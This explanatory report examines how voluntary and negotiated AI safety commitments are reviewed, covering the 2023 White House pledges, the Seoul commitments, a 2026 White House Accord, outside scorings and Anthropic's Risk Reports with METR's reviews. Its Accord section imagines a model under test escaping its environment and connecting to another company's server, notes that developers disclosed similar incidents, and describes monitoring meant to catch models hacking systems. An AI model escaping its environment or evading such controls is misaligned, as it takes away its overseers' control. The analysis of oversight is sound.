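# Review cycles for voluntary and negotiated AI safety commitments

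## What a review cycle is and what it can decide

A review cycle is a repeated procedure in which the parties to a commitment check whether they have kept it, reconsider its terms or decide whether to continue it. Treaties on weapons, trade and the environment have long included such procedures. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made safety commitments, mostly since 2023, and some of these also provide for a later check.

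A hypothetical company pledges to test every new model before release, but sets no date for checking the pledge and names nobody to check it. Two years later, a journalist who wants to know whether the company kept its word has to ask the company, which may answer as it likes or not at all. The same pledge could instead come with a date, a reviewer and a consequence. Every 1 March, an outside laboratory would read the test records for each model released in the past twelve months and publish its findings. If a model had been released untested, the company would take it off the market until it had run the tests. The promise to test is the same in both cases, but with a review, the public learns on a known date whether the company kept it, and the company has to act if it did not.

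Real pledges have resembled the undated pledge. Seven American companies made safety promises to the White House in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of these promises called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Who makes a commitment, and who can change it

Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Their main promises about severe risks are in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a framework. The *International AI Safety Report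 2026* (2026) describes a key part of these documents as "if-then commitments", under which the developer responds in a specified way if a model reaches a capability threshold fixed beforehand. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets one threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model past that point until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

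A framework of this kind is a voluntary commitment, so the company that wrote it can also rewrite it, usually through a procedure it chose. At G42, one of the twelve companies METR covers, an internal governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" in its first line, and its changelog lists five versions between February and July 2026.

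A developer that is free to revise its commitments can use that freedom to be more cautious or to make things easier for itself. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. No outside party had to agree to any of these changes. The exact share is somewhat uncertain, because a language model did the first round of coding and no human other than the author coded independently. A developer may also weaken a commitment in good faith, for example by dropping a test that turned out to measure nothing useful.

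Pledges to governments are also voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the promise that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system", which is close to the invented testing pledge. Because the text belongs to all the signatories, a company that comes to dislike this promise cannot edit it alone, but it can stop acting on it.

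Two or more parties agree on the text of a negotiated commitment, and none of them can change it alone. Treaties are the standard example. *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Raustiala, 2001) describes them as explicit bargains among legally equal states, so governments largely determine in advance how easy their obligations will be to meet. An accord among companies can have the same structure without the legal force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026, is a joint text, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* calls it a voluntary framework and "not a new AI law". A signatory that ignored the accord would be breaking a promise but would not, by that act in itself, violate a statute.

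### Three questions about one promise

Suppose the company with the testing pledge released four models last year, and that the pledge runs for three years.

In an implementation review, the reviewer checks whether the parties did what they promised. Here the reviewer counts four models and four sets of tests, each dated before its model's release, and concludes that the company kept its pledge.

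An adequacy review assesses whether the pledge still fits the risk and whether it should change. Suppose the company's staff used the strongest of the four models internally, with access to the company's code and servers, for five months before its release. The pledge covers only release, so nobody tested the model before that period began. On these facts, the implementation review found that the company fully kept its pledge. An adequacy review could still recommend changing the wording to "before internal use or release", because the pledge didn't cover the risk from internal use.

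A renewal review at the end of the third year decides whether the commitment continues beyond a set date. That decision does not follow automatically from what the other reviews found. The parties might extend the pledge despite its gap because they have no better text ready, or let a well-kept and well-drafted pledge end because a new law imposes the same duty.

A company can also break a promise that was the right one to make, for example by testing only three of the four models it promised to test.

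Raustiala's study of ten environmental treaties for the UN Environment Programme shows that a commitment can be found "kept" even if it changed no one's behaviour. The study separates implementation (the steps that put a commitment into practice) from compliance (whether behaviour matches the rule) and effectiveness (whether the agreement changed behaviour in the intended direction). Countries that never hunted whales comply with the whaling moratorium without doing anything. Some former planned economies met pollution targets because their output had collapsed. Many environmental treaties require little, and according to Raustiala, high compliance with low effectiveness is common. Conversely, governments that signed an ambitious non-binding declaration on nitrogen oxide emissions often fell short of it, but some of them still changed their behaviour markedly.

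In this report, implementation review of AI commitments covers both implementation and compliance. Adequacy review draws on effectiveness but also covers a commitment's fit with future models, since a promise that changed behaviour last year may be poorly suited to next year's models.

Company frameworks provide for different kinds of review. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for separate assessments of whether the framework is appropriate to the risk and whether the company has adhered to it. Microsoft's framework, in METR's collection, commits the company to discussing every six months how the framework may need to improve, which is a question of adequacy. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedural commitments.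 This was only an implementation review, because the policy expressly excluded substantive outcomes from it. None of the twelve update clauses that METR reproduces sets an end date, so the frameworks stand until the companies change them and never come up for renewal review.

### When a review starts

A fixed-date review takes place at an interval set in advance. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Environmental treaties set similar schedules for reporting, which is yearly under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and every three years under the Convention on Migratory Species.

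An event-triggered review starts when something specified happens, such as a serious incident or the arrival of a more capable model. G42, for example, promises to update its framework once a model reaches one of its capability thresholds. How well a trigger works depends largely on who decides that the event has occurred. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess their frameworks when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The developer initially makes that judgement. Raustiala describes a "fire alarm" arrangement, in which individuals or non-governmental organisations instead submit complaints that may lead to a review. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank both have one.

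Continuous review means standing monitoring, data exchange or consultation that does not wait for a review date. For example, under START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, each side kept inspectors at certain facilities of the other around the clock. They inspected every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). START I's successor, New START, dropped the permanent presence at missile plants and relied more on periodic inspections and data exchanges, possibly because continuous monitoring is expensive.

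One clause can combine these timings. The EU code requires a framework assessment when the trigger just described occurs or every twelve months, whichever comes sooner, so a developer that never sees grounds for concern must still do one every year.

Continuous testing of models is different from continuous review of a commitment, though the two are easy to confuse. Signatories to the EU code also commit to assessing a model's risks "continuously" throughout its life, with lighter tests at set points and monitoring after release. The results concern the model. They may show that the framework is out of date, but someone still has to consider whether it is and have the authority to act on the answer.

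### What a review clause has to settle

A review clause has to specify who the reviewers are, what they examine and when, what evidence they use, and what follows from their findings.

The subject of a review can be hard to define in practice. For example, it may be unclear whether an old model counts as a "new model" after the company retrains it on new data and gives it a new tool. SB 53 leaves a similar question to developers, who must describe how they decide that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Raustiala found that review procedures were most developed where commitments were most specific, with the Montreal Protocol's detailed obligations as the leading example. Raustiala also judged many treaty obligations too general for anyone to assess compliance with them, and a promise to "test responsibly" would have the same problem.

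A party may review itself, or it may undergo peer review, in which the parties question one another, usually on the basis of written reports. It may also have an external reviewer, a person or body outside the party that examines its evidence and reports on it. An agreement can require one type of reviewer and still leave open who does the review and how. Under the White House Accord, each company is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard notes that the text establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different examinations.

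Evidence usually comes from the party under review. In the environmental treaties Raustiala studied, governments reported on themselves, often in formats that made comparison hard, and for some treaties fewer than half of the required reports arrived. AI developers' accounts of their own revisions are also incomplete. Zhu compared framework texts with the accompanying changelogs and announcements and found that developers gave no indication of 30% of the material changes. For a further third, they named the commitment or type of commitment without saying how it had changed. A reviewer who relied on these accounts without comparing the old and new texts would miss many of the changes.

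The last item is what happens after the review. Reviewers may be able to publish a finding, recommend new wording, require a correction or end the commitment. If the clause doesn't specify their powers, they can only offer an opinion. The clause also has to set a default outcome, which is what happens to the commitment if the reviewers decide nothing. Suppose the company wants to keep its testing pledge as it stands, the government that received the pledge wants it to cover internal use, and neither gives way. The pledge may then continue unchanged, lapse, or be replaced by a fallback that the parties wrote in at the start.

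Defaults matter most where the parties decide by consensus, because a party that prefers the default can keep it with one formal objection. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. When an update is blocked, the existing list stays in place even as the technology changes. Where the default is expiry, deadlock ends the commitment without anyone having to vote to end it. Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that New START would expire in 2026 without further negotiations.

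Parties rarely settle all of this at the beginning. Raustiala examined environmental treaties that had or were considering a procedure for reviewing compliance, and found none whose original text contained the full system. Some scholars think governments should negotiate the commitment and its review together. Raustiala agrees in principle but doubts that this removes the difficulty, because governments may not accept a strict commitment and strict review together.

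### Review, verification and enforcement

Verification establishes facts. For the testing pledge, it means inspecting the laboratory's logs, confirming the dates and checking that the tested model was the one the company released. Review assesses what those facts mean for the commitment. Enforcement penalizes a party that falls short, for example through a fine or a lost contract. Raustiala defines it as the procedures and actions that compel compliance or deter noncompliance.

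Different bodies may hold these powers, and an agreement may lack one of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities but cannot punish anyone itself. Its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention has review conferences at which states discuss new scientific developments, but it has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

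A much smaller case from AI shows the same gap between review and verification. Zhu reports that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, has an itemised changelog for four versions, but that the texts of the first three are no longer on the portal that hosted them. Readers therefore can't check the changes the company lists against the earlier texts.

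Review still usually operates without enforcement. Most of the compliance review systems Raustiala discusses are not designed to punish. They are meant to show each government that the others are complying, give domestic supporters of a treaty something to cite, and let governments learn from one another's attempts. Raustiala draws these effects largely from theories of international institutions, and they are more expectations than measured results.

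## Pledges to governments: the White House in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and the White House Accord of 2026

Since 2023, AI companies have made three widely reported sets of safety pledges to governments. None has legal force, and they differ in how fully they specify later checks. The 2023 pledge to the White House set no date for a check. The 2024 pledge in Seoul set a single deadline. The White House Accord of September 2026 had no dates when the companies signed it, but they agreed on several about two months later.

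### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not appear on any public list of signatories.

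The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish reports on what their new models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build systems that help with large social problems.

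Under the promise to publish reports, a company that releases an important new model is supposed to describe the model's capabilities and limits, but it has no matching duty to report how it has carried out the eight commitments. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not say who decides whether a particular law meets that condition, and it provides for no renewal review before then.

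Some companies reported on their progress anyway. Google published updates in 2023. Salesforce did so in the autumn of 2024, describing better red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and less toxic output in one feature. MIT Technology Review did its own check in the summer of 2024 and, according to FedScoop, found progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, insider threats, research on societal risks and watermarking. It found less progress on public reporting of capabilities and on channels for outsiders to report problems.

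It is hard to know how much of this progress the pledge caused. FedScoop notes that many of the commitments covered work the companies were likely to be doing already. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a think tank, told the outlet that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing". Companies can keep such a pledge without changing their behaviour, as states can with the environmental treaties Raustiala discusses.

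After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, the news outlet FedScoop conducted something like a renewal review of the pledge by asking all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the commitments they had made to the outgoing administration. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with policymakers or about responsible AI, which did not clearly answer the question. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article records no reply from the other seven, and the White House did not respond.

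None of the quoted companies withdrew, so the pledge continued by default, at least on paper. Three of its sixteen signatories had clearly said they still stood by it. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledge covered. He may well have been right, but outsiders in late 2024 had no agreed way to check.

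### Seoul: one deadline and a promise to explain changes

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Four more have joined since. The twenty include Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI from France, so no single government has authority over all of them.

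The Seoul text is more specific than the 2023 commitments about the documents companies should publish. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France was to host. The framework should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. If a company cannot reduce a model's risk enough, it agreed not to develop or deploy that model.

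The text also allows a company's approach to evolve as the science develops, but a company that changes its approach promises to say so publicly and give its reasons. The promise is useful because it would let outsiders distinguish a considered revision from quietly backing away from a commitment. Zhu found unannounced changes in later framework versions, which suggests that developers have not kept this promise consistently.

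The companies promise to review their internal governance continuously and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them. So the Seoul text covers both adequacy review and implementation review, which the 2023 text did not. Because of the words "if at all", a company can keep the promise about outsiders by stating that it involves none. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text sets no second deadline and doesn't name anyone to read the published frameworks.

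The Paris summit in February 2025 was the obvious occasion to read the Seoul signatories' frameworks. The participants' joint statement noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, but it set up no procedure for assessing the frameworks, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. At the New Delhi summit a year later, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). More than half of the Seoul signatories are American, so a joint review of their frameworks would be difficult to organise without American support, although a voluntary one might not count as global governance in Kratsios's sense.

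METR has instead kept a list of companies with a published framework, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version had eleven companies. NVIDIA then published a framework, and by December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* put the total at twelve out of twenty companies.

According to the earlier list, six of the remaining eight had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether Samsung kept its promise depends on what counts as "a safety framework focused on severe risks", and the Seoul text gives nobody the authority to decide that.

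Twelve out of twenty may also overstate compliance, because a published framework can lack elements that the companies promised to include. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR's categories don't match the Seoul wording exactly, so a missing element doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but a reviewer would ask the company to explain it.

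### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The executives were Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). All six companies had joined the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign the accord.

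The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, including a request that each company set up "four layers of controls and audits".

To see how the layers are meant to work together, suppose a model under test gets out of its test environment and connects to another company's server. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed.

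The company's internal controls should catch the connection. They monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also supposed to prevent models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.

An internal team then checks whether the controls worked. If the alarm went off six hours late, the team has to find out why and see that someone fixes it.

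An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses for itself whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. It might find that the repaired alarm works on the company's main test system but nobody installed it on the others.

Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers. The committee is responsible for making sure the company deals with the problems they find.

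The arrangement in the 2026 accord is more developed than anything in either earlier pledge. It assigns named roles to people outside the teams that build the models and specifies whom they report to. Most of it is narrow implementation review. The team and the auditor examine whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so they could report that everything is in order even if the company intended too little.

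The companies also agreed to meet "on a regular basis" to write updated standards and best practices as models become more capable. These meetings are the Accord's version of adequacy review. The Accord sets no interval for them, and it mentions no participants except the companies that the standards would govern. It adds that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, but does not specify who would decide when.

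The four layers, as Republic World quotes them, set no interval for repeating an audit and no duty to publish its results. The signatories state that the layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditor's reports go to the board committee, so the public would have to base its confidence on the fact that an audit had happened. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the original Accord had no firm deadlines and left the consequences of non-compliance unclear.

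### The milestones for December and January

A White House task force is responsible for the government's part in following up the Accord. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

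On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, quotes much of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, has the fullest quotation on technical controls. The two reports give the following milestones.

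| Layer of the Accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

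The commitments are not equally firm. The News International reported that the companies "must" hold the compliance meeting, but the White House text quoted by CNA says each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January. For the roadmap, the companies have to announce a plan and a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December, but the controls themselves may come much later.

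Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems fair, because compliance will be easier to check than it was in October. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a date it agreed to.

The schedule nevertheless leaves the board committees little to review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to examine a frontier developer's controls before the committee met, and the minimum standards are due on the day of the meeting. A committee that meets on time could confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards exist, but it could hardly know whether they work and would need to meet again in the summer to find out.

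The reported milestones include no such second meeting. Each milestone is scheduled only once, and none of the reports mentions an annual audit or a date for revising the standards. The task force may not last long enough to ask for them. If its 120 days run from the October meeting, they end on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last milestone, though the administration could extend its work.

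The reported milestones add few publication requirements. The companies have to announce the roadmap, so the public should see at least that. The companies have no stated obligation to name the auditor, publish its findings or disclose the board committee's conclusions.

The December meeting did show one advantage of having a group that can convene. Recent discoveries by AI companies had raised fears about the security of encryption, and the officials and companies discussed them there within weeks, although no clause required them to. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". By 4 December 2026 none of the deadlines had passed, so there was no evidence yet on whether the companies would meet them.

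### How outsiders scored the companies

Without official reviews, researchers have done their own. One study scored companies on whether they had visibly done what they promised the White House in 2023. Another scored how much companies promise in the frameworks that followed the 2024 Seoul pledges.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all sixteen signatories on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the companies that signed in July 2023 generally did better than those that joined later. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

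That last result seems to conflict with MIT Technology Review's finding of progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, but they could both be right. A company may have tightened its security and told a reporter so in general terms, without publishing anything that would earn points on a rubric. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments without waiting to be asked, and in a form that others can verify.

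In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. For each company and criterion, 780 pairs in all, the researchers recorded a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes its grade can see the basis for it.

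The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all these leading practices would score 54%, three times the median.

The peer ceiling is probably the most useful number in the study. A company can dismiss a low score against nuclear-industry standards by replying that AI risk management is only a few years old, and the researchers accept that this may explain much of the result. That reply is harder to make about the gap between 18% and 54%, because each missing practice has already been put in writing by at least one competitor. However, the ceiling assumes that one company could combine practices that several companies adopted separately, and a small developer might not have the staff. Siméon Campos, who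 co-wrote the study, also led the earlier work that the criteria come from, so to some extent the researchers graded companies against their own proposal.

The gap was widest in risk governance, the area most closely related to review, where the median score was 20% and the peer ceiling was 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow from established practice elsewhere for governance, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. That would help explain why the peer ceiling in risk analysis was only 39%.

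These results make the 2026 Accord's design look sensible. Companies can set up an internal checking team and a board committee without a scientific breakthrough, and on this evidence many had not promised anything similar in their frameworks.

The study was less encouraging about whether a reviewer could judge compliance with the frameworks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework. The researchers concluded that the frameworks may currently be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

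### Whether the scores measure conduct

Companies can object that studies of this kind measure disclosure rather than conduct. A careless developer with well-written policies might score higher than one that has excellent security but publishes little about it. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement.

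The objection is strongest for the security of model weights. A company has good reasons not to publish details of how it guards its most valuable files, and the Seoul text expressly allows such secrecy. The eleven zeros therefore reveal little about how many companies are vulnerable to a competent thief, but they do show that eleven companies had published no usable evidence about whether they were keeping a public promise.

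The objection largely fails for other commitments, because disclosure was what the companies promised. The 2023 signatories committed to publishing reports on their models' capabilities, and the Seoul signatories committed to publishing frameworks. A company that published nothing broke its commitment, even if it was careful in private.

The SaferAI scores have a slightly different limitation. They measure the content of a promise, so a company whose framework scored 8% or 34% would keep that score whether or not it followed the framework. In this report's terms, the study is closer to an adequacy review than to an implementation review. Wang and colleagues attempted an implementation review, but they had only the evidence that companies had chosen to publish.

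Another risk is that companies will learn to write documents to raise their scores. Adding a paragraph about internal audit costs much less than hiring auditors, and either would raise a score based on documents. SaferAI's researchers cite evidence that companies often respond to public ratings, but a better rating alone would not show whether a company had hired auditors or only added the paragraph.

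The Accord's external auditors could use their access to a company to inspect, for example, the security of its model weights, and then publish only the scope of the inspection, the date and whether the company passed. This would give the public more information than a zero on a rubric, while giving a thief almost none. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors, but the published terms don't require them to release even this much.

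## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other company frameworks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised more review in its own safety policy than in any of its pledges to governments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets an interval for public risk reports, names the people who approve them and sometimes requires an outside reviewer to comment publicly. Anthropic can change any of these rules without an outsider's consent. It has published enough reports and revisions to show how well a developer reviews itself under rules it can change.

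### From draft to published report

Most of the procedure concerns the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes how dangerous its models are, what it does to limit the danger, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, as well as models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either because they could automate research or because they might pursue aims that Anthropic did not intend.

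When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it has to publish a separate analysis rather than wait for its next report. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model is significantly riskier than its predecessors. If researchers start using a model on 1 September but don't conclude until 1 October that it is much riskier, the analysis is due by 31 October.

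Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors.

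The board and the trust therefore usually hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. An extra check is sensible there because every developer in a race can make the same argument.

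Employees provide another check. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on those reports.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy departures from the safety practices in its previous report and any missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements. It calls these goals public targets and not "hard commitments", but some are quite specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself,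 so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

### When an outsider has to review the report

A full external review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

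Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review when neither condition holds. The choice of reviewer needs the trust's approval. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

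Version 3.4 also keeps the roughly annual outside check of procedure, which a punctual but badly argued report could pass.

### Two reports, both on time

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026 and its second in August. METR, the research organisation that tracks company frameworks, reviewed both reports' sections on automated research and development (R&D).

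| Risk Report | Published | Time since previous report | METR published its review |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | None (first report) | 8 May 2026, 73 days later |
| August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 5 months and 3 weeks | 5 November 2026, 83 days later |

Anthropic published the August report ten days before the six-month deadline, and a third report is due by 14 February 2027. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, so Anthropic used all 30 days that the policy allows between that date and publication. It had added the rule allowing this gap on 8 July, a week before the coverage date, explaining that staff could be more thorough if they did not have to include very recent developments at short notice. That is plausible, but the rule also means each report can be up to a month out of date when it is published.

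The outside reviews have been slower. Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models crossed the automated R&D threshold, so neither review was mandatory. The widely read AI blogger Zvi noted in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report either. The 30-day target therefore didn't strictly apply, but the timing suggests that it would be hard to meet. METR published its review of the February report 63 days after receiving the first supplementary material on 6 March. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

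### What METR found in the February report

Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating R&D. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the relevant tests for the results to rule out that it could automate R&D. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support that conclusion. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, Anthropic would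 not have known whether they thought the risk was very low.

Five participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also pointed out that employees may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer when the company follows up only on worrying ones, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

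METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion, because its own tests suggested the same and months of public use had produced no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. The review added little about whether the model was dangerous, but it showed that a weak argument had passed through Anthropic's drafting, internal criticism and executive approval.

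METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic gave it access; outsiders scoring published documents could not have found it. The terms favoured Anthropic, which could veto publication of the whole review. But METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable, and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR described the arrangement as a pilot. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises reviewers much more freedom.

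Anthropic responded by preparing a correction. METR published a second version of its review in anticipation of a clearer account of the survey. This version drops the objection about the missing answer but keeps the overall verdict. METR had likewise expected Anthropic to amend the public text in March, when it reviewed the company's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR had also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would reveal acceleration earlier than a survey could. The August report discussed such leading indicators, whether or not METR's advice was the reason.

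### The threshold that Anthropic crossed between reports

Anthropic's self-review has produced some unfavorable disclosures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in the August report that 133 million contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters over eleven months. It also rated its own safety lower than it had in February.

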